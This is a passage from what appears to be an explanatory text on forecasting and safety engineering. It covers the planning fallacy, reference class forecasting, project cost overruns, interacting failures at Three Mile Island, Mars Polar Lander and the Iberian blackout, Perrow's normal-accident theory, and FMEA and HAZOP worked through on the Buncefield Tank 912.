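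The excess appeared within a day, even when the person whose goal it was never placed a bet. Other users soon pushed prices on outside events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they barely did so for personal goals. Chen and colleagues found that much of the later correction came from the person whose goal it was. The effect is modest, with an excess of about 2 points when they compared questions at the same price, and the questions covered all kinds of goals, not only completion dates. Still, it shows that outsiders do not automatically take the outside view, because a stranger who sees somebody's goal but not their record has little to base it on.

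### Using the record

Even people who know their own record may not use it. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who had a week or two to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Some described how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work and were told to keep this in mind. Others also worked out when they would finish this exercise if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

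| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29.3% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38.1% |
| Recalled it and linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60.0% |

Linking past experience to the current task removed the optimistic bias in students' predictions, but recalling the past alone did not. Individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students became too pessimistic while others remained too optimistic. Making the link would help someone scheduling many similar jobs, since the errors would roughly cancel out, but it did little for a student with one exercise to finish.

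Buehler and colleagues could not tell whether the students' record or the gloomier scenario had made the difference. Newby-Clark and colleagues later found that gloomy scenarios alone had no effect, which suggests that the record had made the difference.

Forecasts based on past experience can also be wrong. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise much earlier. If they had predicted their usual finishing time, they would have been far too pessimistic.

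### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) dates its first practical use to 2004, when Britain's Department for Transport and Treasury adopted it for large transport projects.

1. The planner chooses a reference class, a set of finished projects similar in scope and risk. Here it consists of completed roads.
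2. The planner works out how far each project exceeded its estimate and arranges the results from smallest to largest. In the British procedure, 40% of the roads had overruns of 10% or less, and 80% had overruns of 32% or less.
3. The planner decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the estimate to match. A 50% risk requires an increase of 15%, giving a budget of £115 million. A 20% risk requires 32%, giving £132 million.

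These figures are in constant prices, so inflation comes on top. The planner never has to say what will go wrong with the road.

The same steps work for time. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) defines schedule overrun as the difference between actual and estimated time, divided by the estimate. Suppose a team expects a job to take 20 weeks, and its last ten jobs took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1 times as long as planned. The median is 1.25, so the team has an even chance of finishing within 25 weeks. Eight of the ten jobs took at most 1.6 times the planned time, so the team has about a four in five chance of finishing within 32 weeks. Ten jobs provide very little evidence of how bad the worst delay could be.

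Multiplying the team's own estimate preserves what the team knows about this particular job. That seems wise, given how well the thesis students ranked themselves. Kahneman and Tversky proposed another way to combine the two views:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6, the forecast is 8,800. If *r* were zero, the forecast would be 4,000, because the publisher's estimate would have no predictive value.

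A range needs a similar correction. When people give a range meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically falls outside it in more than 25% of cases. Kahneman and Tversky suggest this is partly because experts assume normal conditions without saying so, and ignore the possibility of war, depression or sabotage. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its class. If *r* is 0.4, it should be 92% as wide, so moderately good information about a project justifies only a slightly narrower range.

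Some forecasters use a statistical model to make the adjustment. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) starts from the past cost and schedule overruns of large dams, then refines the forecast for a proposed dam using facts available before construction begins.

Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Wiese and colleagues say that later tests support reference class forecasting for large construction projects, but the studies they cite are by Bent Flyvbjerg, whose work led to the method, and his collaborators. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that had used the method by then. Wide use doesn't show that the method is accurate, but it has a good rationale and costs little where the records already exist. Buehler thinks it may suit large projects, such as building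 subways, better than small tasks, such as making sandwiches.

### How large overruns get

Recent data show why a planner needs the whole distribution, not just the average. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 projects, excluding inflation, with the estimates at the final decision to build. The figures cover only cost, so planners should not apply them to a schedule.

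| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have almost the same average cost overrun, but IT projects are only half as likely to go more than 50% over budget. The IT projects that do must therefore tend to have larger overruns than the dams that do. If the other 82% of IT projects came in on budget on average, these 18% cost an average of about five times their estimates. An IT manager who adds the average overrun of 73% to every budget will usually have money left over but will occasionally still run out.

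Flyvbjerg and colleagues caution that organisations which keep good records probably manage their projects better than most, so overruns in general may be worse than these. Some of the groups are also very small.

The Olympic Games have a fixed opening date, so planners can't delay them to save money when problems arise, as *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) notes. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists cost overruns for 22 Games between 1968 and 2022, ranging from 2% for Beijing 2008 to 720% for Montreal 1976. The average is 161%, or 135% without Montreal. The median, which a single extreme case affects less, is 123%. A host city would have had to add 277% to its budget to cover four outcomes in five.

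Paris 2024 is a small test of such a forecast. Its estimated overrun is 115%, close to the middle of the overruns at earlier Games, though the final figure could be higher. Those earlier overruns varied so widely that one close match is only weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable.

### Choosing the class

Most projects belong to several classes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general. A broad class provides more data but may mix things that have little in common. A narrow one is easier to compare with the case at hand but may contain too few examples to show what can happen. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic could be the best compromise.

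Old cases can also mislead. The Hong Kong forecasters excluded roads started before 1993 so that the reference class would reflect current planning practice. The choice of data matters even within one type of project. The average overrun was 45% for rail and 20% for roads in an earlier study by Flyvbjerg and others, but 39% and 15% in the latest figures.

Choosing the reference class before looking at its overruns helps prevent a forecaster who wants a low estimate from searching until they find a class that gives one. If two classes seem equally suitable, the forecaster can report both results.

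When every project looks unique and no reference class seems to fit, Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing a different quantity. Even if the costs of developing two technologies aren't comparable, the percentages by which they exceed their budgets might be, because those depend on how realistically people plan.

Fusion power plants are harder to forecast because none has been built. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how planners, including those of the British STEP programme, assemble a mixed reference class from nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. The result depends heavily on the mixture. If we apply the average cost overruns from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, a £10 billion estimate becomes £22 billion if the plant turns out like a nuclear power station, £16 billion if like an aerospace project and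 £13.9 billion if like a railway. Such a class can show that £10 billion is probably too low, but it cannot give a precise figure to replace it. Kahneman and Tversky accept that for some questions, such as when someone will find a cure for a disease, there may be little or no relevant record.

### Other explanations for overruns

An overrun does not prove that the planners committed the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that promoters of large public works may deliberately understate costs and times to win approval. The students they studied did not need to win approval for their thesis predictions, so people can clearly be too optimistic without lying. But the thesis study does not show how much of a railway's overrun is due to honest error.

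Selecting contractors or projects by their estimates can produce overruns even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose five contractors estimate a job that will take 100 weeks, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 weeks. The shortest of the five estimates will average about 88 weeks, so a client who always picks it will see jobs run about 12 weeks late on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the decision to build, partly to avoid distortion from low bids during tendering. Their figures may still reflect selection if governments tend to approve projects whose estimates happen to be too low.

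Wanting to finish early may also distort the forecast. Newby-Clark and colleagues favour this explanation because people ignored their own pessimistic scenarios while observers took them seriously. Brunnermeier et al. (2008) report in *The Planning Fallacy* that, in earlier experiments, forecasts got worse when people were rewarded for speed and better when they were rewarded for accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that the betting site did not overprice outcomes that the person would not want, such as falling ill. However, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rewards for speed work by drawing attention to plans and away from past experience, so motivation and the inside view may be hard to separate.

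Reference class forecasting can correct for all of these causes at once, because past overruns reflect lies, selection and optimism. This works only if the new estimate is about as optimistic as the old ones were. A promoter who knows that officials will add 32% can submit a lower figure, so a reviewer should also compare the original estimate with the actual costs of similar projects.

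## Looking for interactions between parts

Planners can use a record of past overruns to allow for problems they haven't identified, but people who design or run a plant need to know what could go wrong. A fault tree helps when each cause can be considered more or less separately. In a large system, however, much of the trouble comes from how the parts interact.

### Counting combinations

Suppose every part of a device can fail in two ways, as a valve can stick open or shut. A device with 5 parts then has 10 possible single faults. It also has 10 pairs of parts, and each pair can fail in 4 ways, which makes 40 possible double faults. A device with *n* parts has 2*n* single faults and 2*n*(*n* − 1) double faults.

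| Parts | Single faults | Double faults | Triple faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 19,800 | about 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | about 2 million | about 1.3 billion |

An analyst who spent one minute on each case could review the 2,000 single faults of the largest system in about a working week, but would need almost 17 years to review the double faults.

Combinations of faults are worth checking even though any particular pair is very unlikely, because a complex system has so many possible pairs. If each fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a given pair will both occur that year is 1 in 100 million. But with 2,000 possible faults, the chance that at least two occur in the same year is just under 2%.

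The count is also misleading because nearly all the pairs are harmless. A blocked drain in the canteen, for example, doesn't make a dead lamp in the car park any worse. The count also leaves out every case in which parts that work properly interfere with each other. So the analyst needs some idea of which parts can affect which. The design drawings are only a partial guide because they show the intended connections. Two pumps drawn far apart may stand in the same basement, where one flood would stop both.

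### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water became hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure down, and the reactor shut itself down. All this took about eight seconds, and the plant responded as its designers had intended.

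The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the relief valve failed to close when the pressure fell. The control system had cut the power that held the valve open, so a lamp on the control panel went out. The lamp indicated only whether the valve was receiving power, but the operators took the dark lamp to mean the valve was closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

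Backup pumps had started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because two valves were shut, probably since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the lamps that showed the valves were shut. An operator found the problem after eight minutes and opened the valves.

Meanwhile, the emergency cooling pumps had started automatically and were pushing water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they went by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level normally shows how much water the system holds. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because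 the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The top of the reactor core later boiled dry, and about half of the core melted.

One instrument did point to the open valve by showing that the pipe leading away from it was hot. But the operators knew that a valve had been leaking into that pipe for some time, so they were used to high readings, much as the shuttle controllers were used to an odd pH.

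Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this explanation did not go deep enough. It found a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, including deficient training. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes an experiment that gives another reason to be wary of blaming operator error. Anaesthetists read about the same care with either a bad or a neutral outcome, and consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad.

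The operators' mental model, "if the tank is full, the system is full", was accurate in normal operation, when the only steam is at the top of the tank. It has the same flaw as "if the switch is on, current flows", because both assume that the rest of the system is working normally.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on accidents like this one in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems along two dimensions.

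Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, or that the people in charge cannot see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, for example, a leak at the top of a tank made the tank look full. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, each station affects the next and anybody can see which one has stopped.

A tightly coupled system has little slack between one event and the next. The process cannot wait, and there are few substitutes if something is missing. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after it shuts down, whether or not its operators understand what is happening. A university is loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture the following week.

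| | Mostly linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents in which several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He thought better management would not remove them, because the two properties require conflicting kinds of control. In a complex system, people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control because there is no time to improvise.

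Complexity makes it more likely that a forecaster's model lacks an interaction. Coupling determines whether anyone will have time to notice and correct the mistake once the system is running. People with a poor model of a door buzzer can usually recover this way.

### Failing together

Engineers often protect a system by installing two of the same component. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

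Real pumps share things. They may come from the same factory, stand in the same room and get their oil from the same technician on the same afternoon. A failure of several parts from one shared cause is a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It divides a part's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every similar part at once. If *q* is the probability that one pump fails and β is the shared fraction, then

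P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

This changes which improvements are worth paying for. In this model, adding a third identical pump barely lowers the risk from about 1 in 10,000, because whatever stops two pumps will also stop the third. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01, perhaps by buying the second pump from another maker and putting it in another building, lowers the risk to about 1 in 91,000.

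Choosing β is hard because shared failures are rare. One plant's records seldom contain enough of them, so analysts usually have to borrow a figure from other plants. The figure also depends on the type of failure. For a design fault, two identical units in identical conditions have a β of about 1, as Ariane 5's inertial units did. A team that had estimated β from worn bearings would not have anticipated this. Still, even a rough β of 0.1 is far better than the zero an analyst implicitly assumes by multiplying the two probabilities.

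### No broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that looking for failures misses accidents in which every part meets its specification but the parts interact in a way that destroys the system. She based a method of hazard analysis on this idea. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999.

The lander was supposed to descend by parachute, unfold its three legs, drop away from the parachute and brake with its engines. A magnetic sensor in each leg would detect the ground, and the software would then shut off the engines. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the jolt of the legs unfolding could also trigger the sensors. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two readings in a row, and in tests most of these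 false signals lasted that long.

The lander was still hanging from its parachute at that stage, so a false signal did no immediate harm, but the software kept it in memory. When the software began to act on the sensors at a height of 40 metres, it would have treated the stored signal as a touchdown and stopped the engines at once. The lander, descending at about 13 metres per second, would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

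The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. The Board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

The claim that nothing was broken is debatable. The legs unfolded correctly and the sensors reacted to a real movement, but the JPL Special Review Board says the software was meant to ignore early signals and "was not properly implemented". According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engineers understood the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement did not specifically describe them, so the software designers did not properly account for them. If a design mistake counts as a defective part, the lander had one. Leveson's point still holds in a weaker form, because an inspector who checked each part against what its own designers had been told would probably have passed them all.

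How the error survived is at least as useful to a forecaster as the error itself. After a sister spacecraft was lost that September, more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, which left the experts with no concerns. They had considered this failure but accepted an incomplete answer about it. A test might have settled the matter, but NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that none of the test plans required anyone to check that the software could withstand brief false signals. Engineers also did not repeat the full test of the legs after correcting wiring faults.

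### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, by Meyer-Tien, reports that restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by two from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the worst in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by too much voltage.

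Reactive power is the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long power lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage.

That morning, voltage and power flows had begun to swing. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with their agreed procedure, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range. The voltage had at times been low during the swings, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had to switch these by hand, and at 12:32, when about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, there was no time to connect the rest.

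The generators did too little to control the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage support that the rules required. Then generators began to disconnect.

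| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect themselves, but they then stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the generators that remain. The sequence took 24 seconds, so the parts were very tightly coupled. The grid's last defence, which automatically disconnects customers when there is too little power, made no difference. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

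ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already reported that cumulative circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This criterion requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, so it covers the single faults in the table at the start of this section but not the pairs. Red Eléctrica has an interest in describing the event as beyond what it had to prepare for, but the grid did lose far more than one element. The later disconnections were largely consequences of the earlier ones, however, and a planner who treats them as independent will think that such a day is almost impossible.

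The loop is short enough to work out with signs alone, as in de Kleer and Brown's program. Higher voltage makes generators disconnect, which raises the voltage further. Signs cannot show whether such a loop will die out or run away, but comparing the grid's operating limit with the generators' disconnection limits should have caused concern. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Meyer-Tien reports that generators could switch off at 435 or 440. Spain's highest permitted voltage was therefore at or just below the point at which the generators holding the voltage down could disconnect. Both numbers were available beforehand, and an engineer could have compared them without having any particular accident in mind.

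The exact course of events would have been much harder to foresee, partly because the operators could not see all of it. The trade publication pv magazine reports that the panel found they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what the generators supplied. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, they did not know whether the equipment had done what they asked.

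### Cars at dark traffic lights

A system can also fail because many copies of one part need the same thing at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure across almost a third of San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the outage also caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

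Such a backlog can appear abruptly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 15, so nobody waits long. If an outage raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. The staff have enough capacity when cars run into unrelated difficulties, but not when one event puts the whole fleet in the same difficulty. This is the same problem as with the pumps, except that no car has to fail, so testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed it.

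Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Like the inertial units' record on Ariane 4, this good record came from different conditions. Waymo now had more cars, and they could meet more dark signals at once. Waymo is describing its own mistake, and it doesn't say how many requests came in or how long the cars waited. It also names the outage as the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo plans to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks the company once thought prudent.

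### Objections to Perrow

These cases fit Perrow's description well, but cases chosen to illustrate a theory almost always do. The theory has serious critics.

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, among them air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These had very few disasters, although Perrow's theory suggests they should have them often. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to shift authority. Rank matters on a carrier when things are quiet, but during busy flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. If the researchers are right, an organisation can combine central discipline with local improvisation, which Perrow had thought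 incompatible.

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so their work does not show how many others did the same things and still had accidents. Scott Sagan examined one such record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and both the radar and the tape were working properly. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and that extra safety devices sometimes created new interactions.

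Perrow's two dimensions are also difficult to measure. He gave no units for complexity or coupling and placed systems on his chart by judgement. He put power grids on the more linear side, which looks doubtful after the Iberian blackout. In a proper test, people would rate the complexity and coupling of many systems in advance, then compare accident rates for equal amounts of use. Without such a test, supporters can call a system complex because it had an accident, and dismiss a long safe record by saying the accident is still to come. Airliners count as complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since 1984. This does not strictly contradict the theory, although there was nothing in the theory to suggest it would happen.

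Finally, many accidents have simple causes that somebody already knew about. Engineers had warned about the seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and Perrow did not count it as a normal accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that even Three Mile Island was not one. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn the other plants, but no clear warning had gone out by March 1979, when the same interaction confused the operators at Three Mile Island.

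This last objection is the strongest. It shows that an organisation could often have foreseen an accident that the people in the control room could not, though it does not refute the idea that parts interact in unexpected ways. Woods and Cook, who take a position between the two camps, hold that accidents in complex systems need several small failures, each necessary and none sufficient alone, and that all such systems constantly contain weaknesses of this kind. That gives people several chances to prevent an accident. It also means that a list of weaknesses compiled after an accident is poor evidence that the system was unusually dangerous, because an investigator would probably find similar weaknesses at a plant that had not had an accident.

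Perrow's dimensions are therefore more useful for suggesting questions than for reaching a verdict. Someone judging a prediction can ask which effects the operators would be unable to see and how many minutes they would have to react.

### Feedback and delay

People could know every connection in a system and still predict its behaviour badly. In the Iberian grid, effects fed back into their causes, and in many systems this feedback is delayed. Psychologists have tested how well people handle such feedback by giving them small simulated systems to control.

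The psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes one such experiment in *The Logic of Failure*. Participants had to bring a cold store to a set temperature by hand because its thermostat had broken. They could turn a dial and read the temperature, which responded only after a delay. Many turned the dial down, saw no change, turned it down further, and then found the store much too cold. They corrected too far the other way and kept swinging between extremes, like the badly adjusted regulators that Hollan and Hutchins saw hunting in steam plants. Some concluded that there was no sensible relation between the dial and the temperature.

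John Sterman of MIT measured the cost of this mistake in 1989 with a board game about selling beer. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they order from the next player up the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Holding stock costs money, and running out costs more. The only change during the game comes in the fifth week, when customers go from buying four cases a week to buying eight.

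The players' orders nevertheless rose and fell in large waves, and the waves grew as they moved up the chain. On average, the teams spent about ten times as much as they would have under the best simple ordering rule Sterman could find. He analyzed their orders and found that they paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. A manager who orders 12 extra cases every week until the shortage disappears will order 36 and end up with 24 too many. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers and guessed that demand had gone up and down.

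In 2006, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue tested whether players were just reacting sensibly to demand they could not predict. They told players in advance how demand would vary. The waves became smaller but did not disappear, and players still gave too little weight to orders on their way.

People also make mistakes when nothing is delayed or hidden and the problem needs no specialist knowledge. In later work, Sterman and colleagues showed MIT students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Almost everyone could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Many picked the minute with the most arrivals.

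These participants were mostly students in short games with small stakes. Real brewers and refrigeration engineers have years of practice and better instruments, so they probably produce smaller swings than those in the laboratory. But people learn from practice about the delays they meet regularly, and an exceptional condition may involve a loop that nobody has yet seen. When a correction takes time to work, a forecaster can at least write down what is already on its way and when it should arrive before assuming that the operators will know when to stop.

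## Procedures for finding omitted conditions

People who list possible problems from memory miss some, and the catch-all branch rarely makes up for the omissions. Engineers therefore use set procedures that make them ask the same questions about every part, flow or command, even those that seem to need no thought. A single fuel tank can show how four of these procedures differ.

### Tank 912

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room, where three alarms sounded as the level reached successive heights. An independent switch, set above those heights, was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

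The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulators' report on the causes of the explosion, describes a delivery that began at 18:50 on 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The three alarms relied on the same reading, so they stayed silent, and the switch did not react either. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

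The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. The switch had a test lever, which a technician raised to imitate a full tank and then returned to the horizontal. If the lever dropped below the horizontal, the switch stopped working. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the contractors who fitted the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off.

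Hindsight bias is a risk in analysing Tank 912 because we now know which entries in a long list turned out to matter. The standard questions of each procedure would plausibly prompt the entries below, but someone in 2005 could have asked the right question and written down a reassuring answer. The COMAH Competent Authority found that nobody had carried out a risk assessment of the control room, so the accident is not evidence for or against these procedures. An overfilled tank was an obvious danger, but the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected at the time.

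### Part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to a procedure that the American military issued in 1949. The analyst lists the parts and the ways each could fail (its failure modes), then works out how each failure would affect the system. The analysis runs from cause to effect, which people find easier than the effect-to-cause order of a fault tree. For Tank 912, the first rows might look like this.

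| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Sticks | The display shows a steady level and the three alarms stay silent | Independent switch |
| Gauge | Reads too high | The delivery stops early | None needed |
| Switch | Ignores a full tank | No automatic shutdown | Gauge and its alarms |
| Inlet valve | Stays open | Filling continues after a shutdown command | Telephone call to stop the pipeline |
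| Display computer | Stops | No readings from any tank | None, because there is no spare |

The last row records a useful finding, that the depot ran the whole gauging system on one computer with no backup. A part-by-part search is very unlikely to miss this.

The first and third rows are more troubling because the switch is the reason for considering the gauge safe to rely on, and the gauge is the reason for considering the switch safe. Each row is reasonable alone, but FMEA normally takes one failure at a time, so no row covers both failing together. Something close to this happened at the depot, where the COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge increased dependence on the switch, that the frequently disabled switch increased dependence on the gauge, and that managers never examined the two together. The same contractor looked after both, which could plausibly lead to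 a common-cause failure. An easy fix is to reread the finished table and, wherever one part protects another, ask what happens if the protection has already failed.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table made at the depot would probably have omitted the padlock, because nobody there knew what it did, although the switch's manufacturer knew. If the manufacturer's engineers had listed "lever drops" as a failure mode, they would have seen that the lower position had no use on a tank like this. After the accident, they added a pin that stopped the lever from reaching that position. FMEA therefore seems to work best when the part's designers do it, provided that the results reach the people who install the part.

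Analysts often rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This can rank a minor problem above a serious one. An explosion with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while a nuisance alarm with scores of 3, 5 and 5 gets 75. The scores only indicate order, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. A team should review the most severe rows regardless of their product.

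One person with a parts list can start a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in an afternoon, but a large plant needs thousands of rows, most of them dull. Because each row describes how a part can fail, the table omits conditions that arise while every part works, such as a delivery that speeds up.

### Guide words

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A HAZOP starts from what the process is supposed to do. A small team that includes designers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one section of pipe at a time and states the intention for each section, such as "petrol flows into Tank 912 at 550 cubic metres an hour until the tank reaches its working level". The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention and has to explain the deviation each word produces.

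| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No petrol arrives | Another terminal has stopped the pipeline | The level stays flat |
| More | Petrol arrives faster | Another terminal has raised the flow | There is less time to react |
| Less | Petrol arrives more slowly | Another terminal has lowered the flow | The tank fills up on the next shift |
| Reverse | Petrol flows out of the tank | A pump stops and a non-return valve leaks | The level falls and fuels may mix |
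| As well as | Another fuel arrives too | Two batches meet in the pipeline | The petrol is contaminated |
| Other than | Petrol goes to a different tank | Staff misread which line feeds which tank | The other tank overfills |

The first row is easy to pass over, although a stopped delivery and a stuck gauge produce the same flat line on the display. Supervisors could not easily tell the two apart because they had no access to this pipeline's monitoring system and could not see whether the pipeline was running. The level could also stay flat if tankers were drawing petrol off as fast as it came in. At 550 cubic metres an hour, with nothing drawn off, the tank would have gained almost a quarter of its capacity between 03:05 and 05:37. A team that noticed the ambiguity might have asked for a flow reading in the control room.

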